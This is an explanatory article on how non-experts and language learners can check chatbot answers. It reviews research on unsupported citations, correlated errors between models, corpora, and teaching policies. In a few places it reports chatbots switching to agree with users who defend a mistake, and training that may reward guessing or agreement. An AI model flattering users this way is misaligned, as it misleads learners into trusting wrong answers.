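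The style of an answer can make the expert's advantage look larger than it is. Anthropic estimated how many years of schooling people would need to understand users' requests and Claude's replies, and The Decoder reports a correlation of more than 0.92 between the two. But a reply in more advanced language isn't necessarily more accurate. In the same research, Anthropic (2026) reported success rates of 66% on tasks that required a college degree and 70% on those that required less than a high school education. The lower rate may be due to harder tasks, and Claude itself judged whether it had succeeded.

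Models still seem to ask for missing information too rarely. According to *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), more than half of 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant lacked critical information, and the models tested asked for clarification in fewer than 11% of such cases. Larger models did not clearly do better.

Models sometimes fail to detect that a question is ambiguous, but that is only part of the explanation. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models rarely ask users what they mean, although they can detect ambiguous questions. They were even less likely to ask when they had retrieved text, so giving a chatbot web pages could make it more likely to guess what the user wants.

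When models do ask questions, they may stop too soon. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) tested them on problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge that they could solve only by gathering missing facts. The models detected that information was missing, but underestimated how much and stopped before they had enough to determine the answer.

A chatbot can make up for some of what a novice doesn't know by asking a well-chosen question. The learner who asked where to put *actuellement* could not have told the chatbot that this was the wrong word. But if the chatbot had asked whether they meant "I live in Lyon at the moment" or "I live in Lyon, despite what you thought", they could have answered without knowing any more French.

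## What can a non-expert use to check an answer?

A non-expert can check a plain fact fairly well by opening a cited page and finding the sentence that supports it. But chatbots often link to pages that don't support the claim, and in one experiment only about a quarter of people opened any link. Asking a second chatbot takes less effort, but the second chatbot tends to fail on the same questions as the first. For questions about usage, language learners can search a large collection of real texts, though they need to know the language fairly well to interpret what they find.

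### Choosing between two experts

Suppose the learner who met *il m'a posé un lapin* asks a second chatbot, which translates the phrase as "he stood me up" instead of "he played a trick on me". The learner now knows that at least one chatbot is wrong, but not which. In *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman examined the same problem with people: how can a novice decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe? Goldman listed five kinds of evidence:

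- the arguments the experts give
- agreement from other experts
- other experts' assessments of them, including formal qualifications
- their interests and biases
- their track records

#### Arguments

Goldman distinguishes esoteric statements, which only people in the field can verify, from exoteric ones, which outsiders can verify too. Experts' arguments rest largely on esoteric statements, so a novice can rarely judge a conclusion by checking the steps behind it. But a novice can still watch two experts debate, and if one answers every objection while the other never manages to, the first probably knows more. Quick, smooth replies may also suggest greater knowledge, but Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without having it.

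A chatbot replies quickly and smoothly to nearly every objection, whether it is right or wrong, so the fluency of its replies is almost worthless as a sign that its answer is correct. Statements that a non-expert can check are more useful. For example, if a chatbot supports its translation of an idiom by naming a dictionary entry, a learner who doesn't know the idiom can look up the entry.

#### Agreement

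Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, even if the guru is usually right. The same reasoning applies to less devoted followers. Suppose experts X and Y both assert a claim. Once a novice has taken X's opinion into account, Y's agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

P(Y agrees, if X asserts the claim and it is true) / P(Y agrees, if X asserts the claim and it is false)

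If Y agrees with X 80% of the time whether or not X is right, Y's agreement doesn't change the odds that X is right. Agreement is evidence that X is right only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong.

In an invented example, a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a chatbot is nine times as likely to confirm a true claim as a false one. If the chatbot confirms the claim, the probability that it is true rises to 90%. Confirmation from a second, equally reliable chatbot with unrelated errors would raise it to 98.8%. But if the second chatbot agrees with the first 95% of the time when the first is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong, the probability rises only to 93.4%.

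#### Qualifications and interests

Goldman treats qualifications as another form of agreement, because examiners pass candidates who have mastered what they, the examiners, consider fundamental. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is a test score. When a person passes an exam in English for scientists, an employer can reasonably assume that they also know related things the exam left out. That assumption is less safe with chatbots, as Šekrst and Kovačić's test of grammar and technical terms showed.

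Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs to show how much interests can matter. Studies sponsored by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions 5% of the time, compared with 38% for studies with nonprofit sponsors. A novice who knows who paid for a study can take this into account.

A chatbot's training may have rewarded it for guessing or for agreeing with users. This can distort its answers as a personal interest would, even though the chatbot gains nothing by persuading a learner that an idiom means one thing rather than another. Goldman thinks a bias is especially hard for novices to detect when a whole field shares it, since every expert they consult has it. Rival chatbots could easily share a bias too, because their developers train them on much of the same text and by similar methods.

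#### Track record

Goldman thinks an expert's past success may be a novice's best evidence. Novices can't always tell whether an expert's answer is right when it is given, but Goldman points out that they can check some answers later. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a driver who knows nothing about engines can tell whether a mechanic's repair worked.

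A chatbot user can keep a similar record of answers that later proved right or wrong, but it takes many answers to show that errors are rare. Someone who verifies 60 answers and finds no mistakes can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. To be equally confident that it is below 1%, they would need about 300 answers without a mistake.

The record also covers only one model and one kind of question. A chatbot that has been right about French verbs may be wrong about Breton proverbs, and developers replace their models every few months. The new model may be worse in some respects. Claude Opus 5, for example, had a higher hallucination rate than Opus 4.8. People also politely ignore many mistakes about usage, so the user never learns of them.

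Some philosophers doubt that novices can do much with such evidence even when the experts are human. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that the evidence won't reliably move people from doubt to a better justified judgement. Goldman concludes that novices are often in a difficult position, but that they can sometimes verify an expert's track record and then trust people whom that expert has trained or recommended.

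### When only experts can recognise experts

In some fields, novices may be unable to judge experts by their track record. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls a field "obvious" if outsiders can see whether its experts succeed. Most people can't follow an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but they can see that planes rarely crash, which gives them a reason to trust the profession and its licences. In "subtle" fields, outsiders can't tell good work from bad. Particle physics is probably subtle, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that their reactors work.

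Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if it has no such test and no link to a field that has one. People need expertise in such a field to recognise its experts. Nguyen's most likely examples are morality and art appreciation.

People on an island can still benefit from advice if their judgement is fairly good. If it is poor, they may choose a bad adviser, who makes their judgement worse, which leads them to choose even worse advisers. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and notes that it can happen to people who are neither lazy nor dishonest. A chatbot could make this worse, because models sometimes switch to agreeing with users who defend a mistake. Someone with poor taste in poetry could argue with a chatbot until it praised a bad poem, and would then take the praise as confirmation.

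Most reference questions are not on islands. An engineer can measure the heating value of coke, and French speakers react when someone misuses an idiom. But in some fields, which Nguyen calls "cognitive swamps", tests exist but outsiders can hardly use them. High-end finance is an example. A learner who wants to know whether a paragraph sounds elegant may be in a similar position. So may a learner of Plains Cree who doesn't know any speakers.

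### Opening the pages a chatbot cites

When a chatbot links to a web page, a non-expert can check part of its answer. A reader who doesn't know the heating value of coke can still see whether the linked page gives the same figure as the chatbot. The page may be wrong, but it gives the reader a source besides the chatbot.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested how often this check would succeed. They asked 14 models to research questions on the web and write reports with links. A program tested whether each link opened. An AI judge then read the page and decided whether it was on topic and whether it supported the specific claim. The table shows four of the models.

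| Model | Link opened | Page on topic | Page supported the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

At least 46% of GPT-5.4's citations led to a page that was on topic but didn't support the claim. A reader who opened the links and only skimmed the pages would have found almost nothing wrong. To notice the problem, the reader would have had to look for the particular figure or statement on the page.

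An unsupported claim may still be true. The judge failed a citation if the page contradicted the claim, if the page didn't mention it, or if the judge was uncertain. Onweller and colleagues also treated a link at the end of a passage as the source for every earlier sentence without its own link, though some of those sentences may have come from elsewhere.

Longer research made the citations less reliable. When researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from two to 150, the share of GPT-5.4's citations that supported their claims fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. A long report with dozens of links may therefore look better researched than a short answer but contain more claims that its sources don't support.

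#### How much the measurements differ

Other researchers have counted support in different ways. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek chats donated by 613 people, and sent 1,000 real prompts to newer models. They split the replies into single claims and compared each with the pages the chatbot had found. The AI company Oumi tested AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results. *DeepTRACE* (2025) examined AI search engines and research tools. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed answers about the news.

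The table also includes DRBench, a 2025 test of research tools that *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises.

| Systems | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four chatbots, real chats and tests | Claims that the link right after them supported | 30–46% |
| 11 leading models writing reports | Cited claims that the page supported | 39–77% |
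| Google AI Overviews, early 2026 | Correct answers that the linked pages fully supported | 44% |
| Three AI search engines, 2025 | Accurate citations | 40–68% |
| Four AI assistants on the news, 2025 | Answers without serious sourcing problems | 69% |
| Research tools in DRBench, 2025 | Citations whose page supported the claim | 78–94% |

Amani and colleagues counted every claim in a reply, including those with no link nearby, which helps to explain their low figures. Apart from the journalists' assessments, most of these judgements came from AI models, which also make mistakes. The tasks differed too. The figures vary so widely that a reader can't assume a link supports the sentence beside it.

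More accurate answers don't necessarily come with better sources. A study reported by The Decoder found that Google's AI Overviews became more accurate when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Google disputes the study. The kind of website linked didn't help much in spotting errors either. Facebook was a source for 5% of the correct answers and 7% of the wrong ones, so a reader who distrusted every answer with a Facebook link would have caught few mistakes.

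#### What a missing source can reveal

In Amani and colleagues' study, between 14% and 53% of claims matched a page that the chatbot had found but not linked, so readers couldn't see the support. At least 15% to 20% matched none of the pages. The researchers had an AI model rate the claims for accuracy on a scale of up to five. In ChatGPT's replies, claims supported by the nearest link averaged 3.47, those that matched only an unlinked page averaged 3.33, and those without support averaged 2.84. A claim that a reader can't find on any page is therefore more likely to be wrong, but many such claims are probably right.

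Invented links were rare, at 1% to 2%, so checking that a source exists catches few of a chatbot's mistakes. The same check would have exposed some of the suspicious language books on Amazon.

Some answers come without links because the chatbot hasn't searched. Given the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3 searched the web for 140 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. When a chatbot does search, it chooses from a limited set of sites. Reddit and YouTube were prominent in the results that ChatGPT and Grok received but absent from Claude's. Two chatbots that search may therefore use different evidence, so their agreement is a little more informative than if both had answered from memory.

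#### Few people open the links

Sources help only if people read them. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun ran seven experiments in which more than 10,000 people used ChatGPT or Google to research topics such as growing vegetables, then wrote advice for a friend. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow* reports that about 800 of them took part in an experiment with a version of ChatGPT that provided links, and that only about one in four clicked on any.

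Even people who open a link may not open the one that would reveal a mistake. ChatGPT's replies in Amani and colleagues' data had an average of four links. Suppose one of the four doesn't support the claim it is cited for, and a quarter of readers each open one link at random. Only about 6% of readers would open that link, and some of them would not read far enough to notice the problem.

People may check more when they care about the answer. Someone writing advice about vegetables for an imaginary friend has little reason to read further, less than a student writing an essay. Melumad and Yun found that people who used ChatGPT learned less deeply than those who used Google, even when ChatGPT's answers included links. Google users had to read several pages and fit the information together, which would also have given them more chances to notice a contradiction.

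### Searching real texts for a phrase

Web pages are less useful for checking whether people really use a certain phrase, because few pages discuss it. A corpus can provide direct evidence. When a learner searches for *powerful tea*, the software counts how often it occurs and shows each example in its sentence. A search for *strong tea* will return far more examples, so the learner can tell which phrase is normal without a chatbot's explanation.

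Many corpora also list the words that most often appear near a given word, and let users limit the search to one country or type of text. Someone writing for a British reader can then see what British writers prefer. A corpus of texts from before chatbots became common is also useful because no chatbot could have written its examples.

A corpus can also help with meaning. A learner who reads ten sentences containing *poser un lapin* will probably see that they describe people waiting in restaurants for someone who never arrives. But a beginner may not know enough French to understand those sentences.

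A phrase may be missing from a corpus only because the corpus is too small. A phrase that people use once in every 100 million words has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a corpus of 10 million words. It would almost certainly appear in a corpus of a billion words. Learners of widely spoken languages can use corpora that large, but learners of small languages often can't.

#### What students made of a corpus

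In *Integrating critical corpus and AI literacies in applied linguistics*, Pérez-Paredes, Curry and Aguado Jiménez (2025) had 37 university students of English use a corpus. Most were native Spanish speakers, and their English ranged from upper-intermediate to advanced (B2 to C1). None had used a corpus to learn a language before.

After 50 minutes of training on corpora, the students searched text from British websites for words about personal qualities and relationships. For each word, they named two or three words that often appear with it, described its usual context and meaning, and decided whether it was positive or negative. The researchers gave each answer up to two points, depending on how well corpus evidence supported it. The table shows the average scores for five of the words.

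| Word | Words that appear with it | Usual context | Positive or negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| *haughty* | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| *chauvinistic* | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| *shrewd* | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| *well-matched* | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| *scowl* | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.3 |

The students did well with three of the adjectives but had trouble with *scowl*. Some reported that it often goes with "Zelda" and "Fayette", which were names in a piece of fan fiction that happened to be in the corpus. None mentioned the more useful pattern, that the verb is much more common in stories than in other kinds of text. A reader who knew the verb well would have ignored the names at once.

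Other students gave sensible answers they could not have found through the search, such as *witty* and *astute*. They may have relied on what they already knew or on another source. Either way, they were not using the corpus to test their ideas.

The researchers set separate exercises for the corpus and ChatGPT, so the students did not use the corpus to check the chatbot. When students asked ChatGPT for alternatives to a sentence about the active and passive voice, some got the sentence in the other voice, some got synonyms for the verb, and others got an explanation. One advantage of a corpus is that it gives everyone the same results for the same search, so a student who misreads them can show a teacher exactly what they saw.

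### Asking another AI model

Asking a second chatbot is a quick way to check a doubtful answer, but it helps little if the second makes the same mistakes as the first. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how much such mistakes overlap. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including two large sets about facts and cultures. They chose questions that both people and models often got wrong, and took the most common answer among three people as the human answer.

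The errors of Claude Sonnet and Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, where 0 means their errors are unrelated and 1 means the two models always fail on the same questions. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41.

If two sources each get 35% of questions wrong and their errors have a correlation of 0.60, the second is right on 26% of the questions that the first gets wrong. With a correlation of 0.41, it is right on 38%, and with unrelated errors it would be right on 65%. So on questions like these, three ordinary people would correct more of a model's mistakes than a second model would, but both would miss most of them.

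A second chatbot is more useful when it disagrees, because that gives the user a reason to open a dictionary.

#### Help that makes errors harder to catch

Shi and colleagues also tested people working with two kinds of AI help. In one, Claude Sonnet suggested up to three answers, in random order, with short reasons. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller steps and filled in the ones it was confident about. People could change Gemini's answers and had to complete the remaining steps themselves.

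| | Three suggestions (Sonnet) | Smaller steps (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy without help | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Overall accuracy with help | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where the model was wrong, without help | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Accuracy where the model was wrong, with help | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Change where the model was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

Help barely changed people's overall accuracy, but it changed which mistakes they made. With help, they were right more often when the model was right and much less often when it was wrong. On the questions the model got wrong, they gave about 44% fewer correct answers with three suggestions and about 40% fewer with smaller steps. The overall scores don't show that help made people worse at catching the model's errors, which is the purpose of a checker.

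Showing people several answers did not make them consider the alternatives more carefully. Shi and colleagues looked at cases from two sets of questions where Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another suggestion was right. People who picked one of the suggestions chose the right one 11% of the time on one set and 16% on the other, though choosing at random would have been right at least a third of the time. People couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so its wrong answer must have been more convincing.

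With the other form of help, Gemini filled in 96% of the steps on the questions about cultures, so people mostly reviewed its answers instead of working out their own.

These comparisons don't prove that the help caused the differences. Shi and colleagues also judged whether a model was "wrong" by answers it gave separately, which may have differed from the suggestions people saw. Neither assistant could search the web. On a set of 300 factual questions, people with three suggestions scored 26.3 points lower than people without help, and the gap might have been much smaller with an assistant that could look up facts.

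#### Knowing when to overrule the model

People and models could in principle correct many of each other's mistakes. Sonnet alone got 65.3% of the questions right. Someone who always knew whether to believe Sonnet or the unassisted human answer would have scored 78.0%. Shi and colleagues tested rules for choosing between the two across 260 combinations of questions, confidence measures and sources. On average, even the best rule for each combination did 0.3 points worse than always using the better source. A user who trusts whichever answer seems more certain probably won't do better.

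Non-experts may do better if AI finds evidence for them without giving an answer. In a 2026 study by Jain and colleagues, cited by Shi and colleagues, people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence but not the model's verdict. A learner can try something similar by asking a chatbot to find three pages that explain a phrase, and reading them before asking what the phrase means. Writing down an answer before seeing the chatbot's might also help, as it may have helped the people who rated teaching videos before seeing EduPanel's scores.

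### Shorter answers, warnings and buttons

Developers can also change the chatbot itself. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, learners had about a 15% chance of reporting each planted error. In a 2026 follow-up, the researchers tested a chatbot that gave shorter replies and one that always expressed uncertainty.

Shorter replies helped learners detect errors that involved faulty logic. A reader who doesn't know the subject can still notice that a conclusion doesn't follow, and this is presumably easier when there is less to read. But the learners did not consult other sources more often, so shorter replies are unlikely to help them catch a wrong date or definition that is consistent with the rest of the reply.

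The chatbot that always expressed uncertainty led learners to accept fewer wrong answers, but it had mixed effects on how much they learned. A warning on every reply can't show which replies are wrong, so some learners may doubt good explanations too, or stop using the chatbot without turning to anything else. Li and colleagues conclude that signals of uncertainty need to be more credible. A chatbot that expressed doubt only when it was likely to be wrong would be more useful, but current models' hedges are poor indicators of when they are wrong.

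#### Conversation and credibility

In Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar's Penn State experiment, 477 people thought they were trying out a new health assistant. Each person sent it one ready-made question and got a wrong answer, in either a more or a less conversational style. McVerry reports that one answer claimed ginger could treat cancer better than chemotherapy. People found such claims more credible in the more conversational style.

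The format may matter even when the words are the same. In two experiments from 2024, Anderl and colleagues had people rate the credibility of accurate and partly inaccurate information that appeared to come from a text chatbot, a voice assistant or an online encyclopedia. People were better at detecting inaccuracies when they read the information as a fixed encyclopedia text. The experiments took place before many chatbots regularly searched the web and showed sources, so the difference may have changed. Still, the finding suggests that asking a chatbot for a plain, article-style answer is an easy precaution when accuracy matters.

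#### Making people check

Liao and Sundar also tested ways to encourage checking. Some people saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button that let them check whether evidence supported the answer, and some of them had to click it. The rest had no way to check.

The icon alone did not make people more sceptical. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims. When clicking was optional, nearly half of the participants clicked, about twice the share who opened a link in Melumad and Yun's experiment. Clicking one button may take less effort than choosing among links and reading a page, and the health questions may also have seemed more important than gardening.

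The experiment used only wrong answers, so it couldn't show whether the buttons helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who chose to click may also have been more sceptical to begin with. A real button would be only as reliable as the check behind it, and if a language model did the checking, it could approve the chatbot's errors.

### How much knowledge each aid requires

The table ranks the aids by how much knowledge of the subject they require, from least to most. The order is approximate because it depends on the question.

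| Aid | What the user needs to know | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A verification button | Nothing | Errors that the automatic check makes too |
| A second chatbot | Nothing to compare the answers, but more to settle a disagreement | Errors that both chatbots make |
| A cited page | Enough to find and understand the statement | Errors on the page and facts that it leaves out |
| A track record | How to verify past answers, or recognise when events have settled them | Errors in other subjects and in newer models |
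| A corpus | Enough of the language to interpret examples | Rare phrases and the reasons behind usage |
| The chatbot's own explanation | Most of what an expert would know | Errors that contradict nothing the user knows |

Shorter replies help non-experts spot faulty logic, which takes little knowledge of the subject, but help much less with false facts. Their place in the ranking therefore depends on the type of error.

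The aids at the top require little knowledge because they leave the checking to another system, which users have to trust instead. A cited page is often the best compromise for a date, a figure or a quotation, because most adults can tell whether a page contains it. They need more knowledge if the page gives several figures for different conditions, or if two pages disagree.

Corpora rank lower because a search produces examples rather than an answer, but they become more useful as learners improve. An advanced learner of French can read 20 sentences from a corpus and see that a chatbot has recommended an old-fashioned phrase, while a beginner may have to trust the chatbot or ask a teacher.

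All these aids are better for checking what a chatbot includes than for finding what it leaves out. A patient can confirm every statement in a reply about food poisoning without learning that diabetes makes vomiting more dangerous. A general medical article on vomiting might mention diabetes in a list of warning signs, and a reader with diabetes would notice it. To find an omission like this, people need to read at least one source that covers the whole topic, not only the sentence the chatbot cited.

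## How should teachers and learners use chatbots as reference tools?

Learners can reasonably rely on a chatbot's answer when a mistake would do little harm, even if they can't check it. When a mistake would matter, they need a source they can read for themselves or someone who knows the subject. Teachers can do some of the checking in advance, and a short workshop can get pupils to question a chatbot's answers more, but teachers and pupils will still miss some errors.

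Advice to schools and students follows four main policies, which differ in how well they expect learners to check answers.

| Policy | What it assumes about learners |
|---|---|
| Ask only what you can verify | Some can judge the answers, and the rest should not ask |
| Teach the basics first | They can check once they know the basics |
| Train learners to question answers | They can learn to check without learning much more of the subject |
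| Have experts check in advance | They will miss many errors, so someone else has to look first |

### Ask only what you can verify

In 2023 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, published a guide to ChatGPT for universities that includes a decision chart by Aleksander Tiulkanov, a lawyer who specialises in AI. According to the chart, ChatGPT is safe to use when it doesn't matter whether the output is true. When it does matter, people should use ChatGPT only if they have the expertise to verify the output and are willing to take responsibility for any errors they miss.

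Universities have continued to share the chart. Capilano University's *AI inaccuracy*, a Canadian library guide, reproduces it and tells readers to verify every word and sentence. Université Laval's *Est-ce que je peux utiliser un robot conversationnel?* adapts it in French and advises people who lack the knowledge to judge the content not to use a chatbot at all. Ontario Tech University's *Using ChatGPT* also offers students a flowchart for deciding whether ChatGPT is safe or appropriate.

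The rule makes the most sense where errors are dangerous and a qualified person is easy to reach. A parent who can't judge a dose of children's medicine should ask a pharmacist, and loses little by not asking a chatbot. People also apply the rule before they see an answer, so a fluent reply can't persuade them.

Brief lessons can teach people to make this kind of distinction. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested a short animation and a set of images on Australian adults without university education. Compared with a control group, people who saw either one were less willing to ask ChatGPT higher-risk health questions, but about as willing to ask lower-risk ones. The trial analysed 592 people and measured what they intended to do, so they may behave differently when they are ill.

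The main objection is that the rule shuts out the people with most to gain, because anyone who can verify an answer from their own knowledge hardly needs to ask. Someone who doesn't know what *il m'a posé un lapin* means, for example, can't verify a chatbot's explanation that way. In the dictionary experiments, learners often did better with a chatbot even though they could not have vouched for all its answers.

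A looser reading of "expertise to verify" would include knowing how to use a good dictionary. Most learners of French would then qualify, and many learners of Plains Cree still would not, which seems right. But a learner who has to confirm every idiom in a dictionary might as well start with the dictionary. The looser rule is more useful for writing, where finding a phrase is harder than confirming it. For example, a learner who wants the French for "she stood me up" can get *poser un lapin* from a chatbot and then look it up under *lapin*.

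The computer scientist Peter Purgathofer objected in 2023 that the chart treats every output as either true or false. The phrase "heart and blood vessel diseases", for example, is accurate, but its style is wrong for a biotechnology student's report.

An article from Bocconi University sorts chatbot uses by task rather than by the user's expertise. It rates paraphrasing and translation as generally low-risk, because the chatbot only transforms what the user has already written. It rates explaining concepts and retrieving facts as high-risk. This may be right for people who can read both languages, but for everyone else translation could easily be the riskier task. Museum visitors who knew only some Spanish missed translation errors that changed the meaning, whereas almost anyone can check a plain fact by looking it up.

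### Teach the basics first

Tiffany Li, who led the experiment with planted statistics errors, suggests that chatbots may not suit students who are meeting a concept for the first time. According to Stevens News, Li thinks students could use them later, when they know the basics and are preparing for a test. Many participants checked only replies that conflicted with what they believed, so students who know more will probably check more.

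Li suggests this as a possible precaution, but the experiment did not compare an early start with a late one. Practice scores dropped more among people who knew less statistics, which supports changing the order only indirectly, because those people may also have differed in other ways.

The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, recommends a similar sequence in its *Digital Education Outlook 2026*. It says students should first build knowledge and skills without generative AI, then with AI tools made for education, and only then with general-purpose chatbots. The OECD mainly worries that students who get ready-made answers will not learn to do the work themselves.

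The OECD describes a field experiment in Türkiye in which access to GPT-4 raised students' performance by 48% with the standard version and by 127% with a version designed for tutoring. Once they lost access, students who had used the standard version did 17% worse than those who had never had GPT-4, while those who had used the tutoring version did about as well. This is a good reason to have students practise without a general-purpose chatbot at first, but it doesn't show that they would catch more of a chatbot's errors if they started using one later.

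Researchers could directly test when learners should start using a chatbot by giving one to some classes in the first week of a course and to others in the fifth. From the fifth week on, both groups would encounter the same few planted errors, and they would take a final exam without the chatbot. The researchers would also need to measure what the late starters lost by going four weeks without its help. If the chatbot was right 99% of the time, that loss could easily outweigh the errors they avoided.

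Teaching the basics first probably works best in a subject like introductory statistics, where everything that follows builds on a few ideas. A student who understands the median can reject many wrong statements about it. The basics help less with checking claims about vocabulary, because someone can finish a French course with excellent grammar and still not understand why a particular word appears in a novel.

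People also look up the things they don't know. Even the experienced raters of teaching videos accepted a false statement about cell division. Schools can't fully control the order either, because students have chatbots at home. The OECD acknowledges that students use generative AI with or without their teachers' approval.

### Train learners to question answers

Teachers can try to make learners more critical of chatbots' answers. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop for pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French middle school. The pupils learned how language models work and why fluent answers can be wrong or incomplete. They then practised on tasks unrelated to the later test. For each task, they predicted whether a prompt would produce a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the reply and revised the prompt if necessary.

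Two days later, 116 pupils, 76 who had attended and 40 who had not, used a chatbot, in most cases GPT-4o mini, to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. The pupils did not know that half the prompts left out important information, which made a vague or incomplete answer likely. The problems were on paper so that pupils could not paste them into the chatbot.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
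|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score for final answers (of 20) | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop's clearest effect was on follow-up questions, which pupils who attended asked about twice as often (0.80 standard deviations, a large effect by the usual standards). The difference in final scores was statistically significant but only about 0.3 standard deviations. Pupils who attended also distinguished more sharply between replies to complete and incomplete prompts when judging whether a reply was correct.

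Training also seemed to make rewriting a prompt less risky. Pupils without training scored about four points lower, out of 20, when they replaced a complete prompt than when they accepted one, presumably because they left out information the chatbot needed. Pupils who had attended the workshop showed no such drop.

However, the workshop did not significantly improve pupils' overall ability to tell complete prompts from incomplete ones. Clerc and colleagues suggest that it mainly helped pupils act on problems they noticed. Such a workshop could help people like the participants in Li's study who probably saw errors but did not report them.

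The groups may also have differed from the start. The school assigned whole classes according to their timetables, and the researchers had no measure of the pupils' science ability. They left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. A test after two days can't show whether the habits last.

More importantly for reference use, the study did not cover checking facts against outside sources. An incomplete prompt tends to produce an answer that looks too general, so a pupil can see that it doesn't solve the problem. But "He played a trick on me" looks like a complete answer, so a pupil from the workshop would have no more reason to question it than anyone else.

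#### When training makes people reject good answers

A shorter lesson had worse results. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. One group read a brief introduction to ChatGPT, and the other read a longer text that also covered how it works, its limitations and how to use it well. Both groups then solved eight maths puzzles with recommendations from GPT-4o, half of which were wrong.

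Reading the longer text made students more suspicious of the recommendations but no better at choosing which to believe. They rejected 36.8% of the correct recommendations, compared with 19.1% in the other group, a statistically significant difference. They accepted 48.7% of the wrong ones, compared with 55.9%, but that difference was not significant. About 44% of the recommendations they accepted were therefore wrong, compared with 41% in the other group.

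Students spent about four minutes on the longer text, so it hardly compares with a two-hour workshop. The experiment had 36 students, so it could also have missed a moderate drop in over-reliance. Puppart and Aru cite two earlier studies in which short texts did reduce over-reliance, but both used simulated AI systems, not a chatbot.

Taking longer didn't clearly help either. Students who spent more time on their first decision accepted fewer wrong recommendations but also rejected more correct ones, as you would expect if some people were more doubtful than others.

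Other research suggests that telling people to distrust AI in general can backfire. The German research centre TRR 318 reports experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified geometric shapes with advice from an AI that became less reliable over time. Urging people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse. Classifying shapes is very different from reading a chatbot's explanation, but in both cases sceptical people risk rejecting good advice along with bad.

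In *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students solving quiz problems with ChatGPT, students ignored a correct suggestion and then answered wrongly in 14.6% of cases. They followed an incorrect suggestion to a wrong answer in only about 4%. The gap may just mean that ChatGPT was usually right, which would give students few chances to make the second mistake. Even so, a teacher who urged that class to distrust ChatGPT would have been addressing the less common mistake.

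#### Knowing better and doing it anyway

Some critics doubt that AI literacy is enough to protect users. *I know very well, but all the same…*, a November 2026 blog post from 4TU.Ethics, argues that knowing how a chatbot works is necessary but not sufficient, because the problem often lies in what people want. The post begins with ELIZA, a simple program that Joseph Weizenbaum created in the 1960s to imitate a therapist. His secretary had watched him build it and knew it was only a program, but after a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room.

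The post is about harmful attachment to chatbots and doesn't discuss factual errors. Its argument could still apply to a student who knows that chatbots make mistakes but wants to finish an essay before midnight. If so, giving people a reason to care about accuracy should help more than another lesson on how language models work.

Paying people to be accurate evidently helps only a little when they can already see an AI's answer. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with a model that usually got the questions wrong. Among people using AI, payment for accuracy raised the share of right answers from 9% to 16%, but people without AI got 27% right. Admissions of ignorance rose from 3% to 8%, compared with 44% among people without AI.

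Knowledge of AI may also bring misplaced confidence. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports that people with more AI literacy overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than others did. In the French workshop study, pupils' self-reported attitudes and abilities did not reliably predict how they used the chatbot or how well they did. To find out whether training has worked, teachers should therefore watch what pupils do instead of asking them how critical they are.

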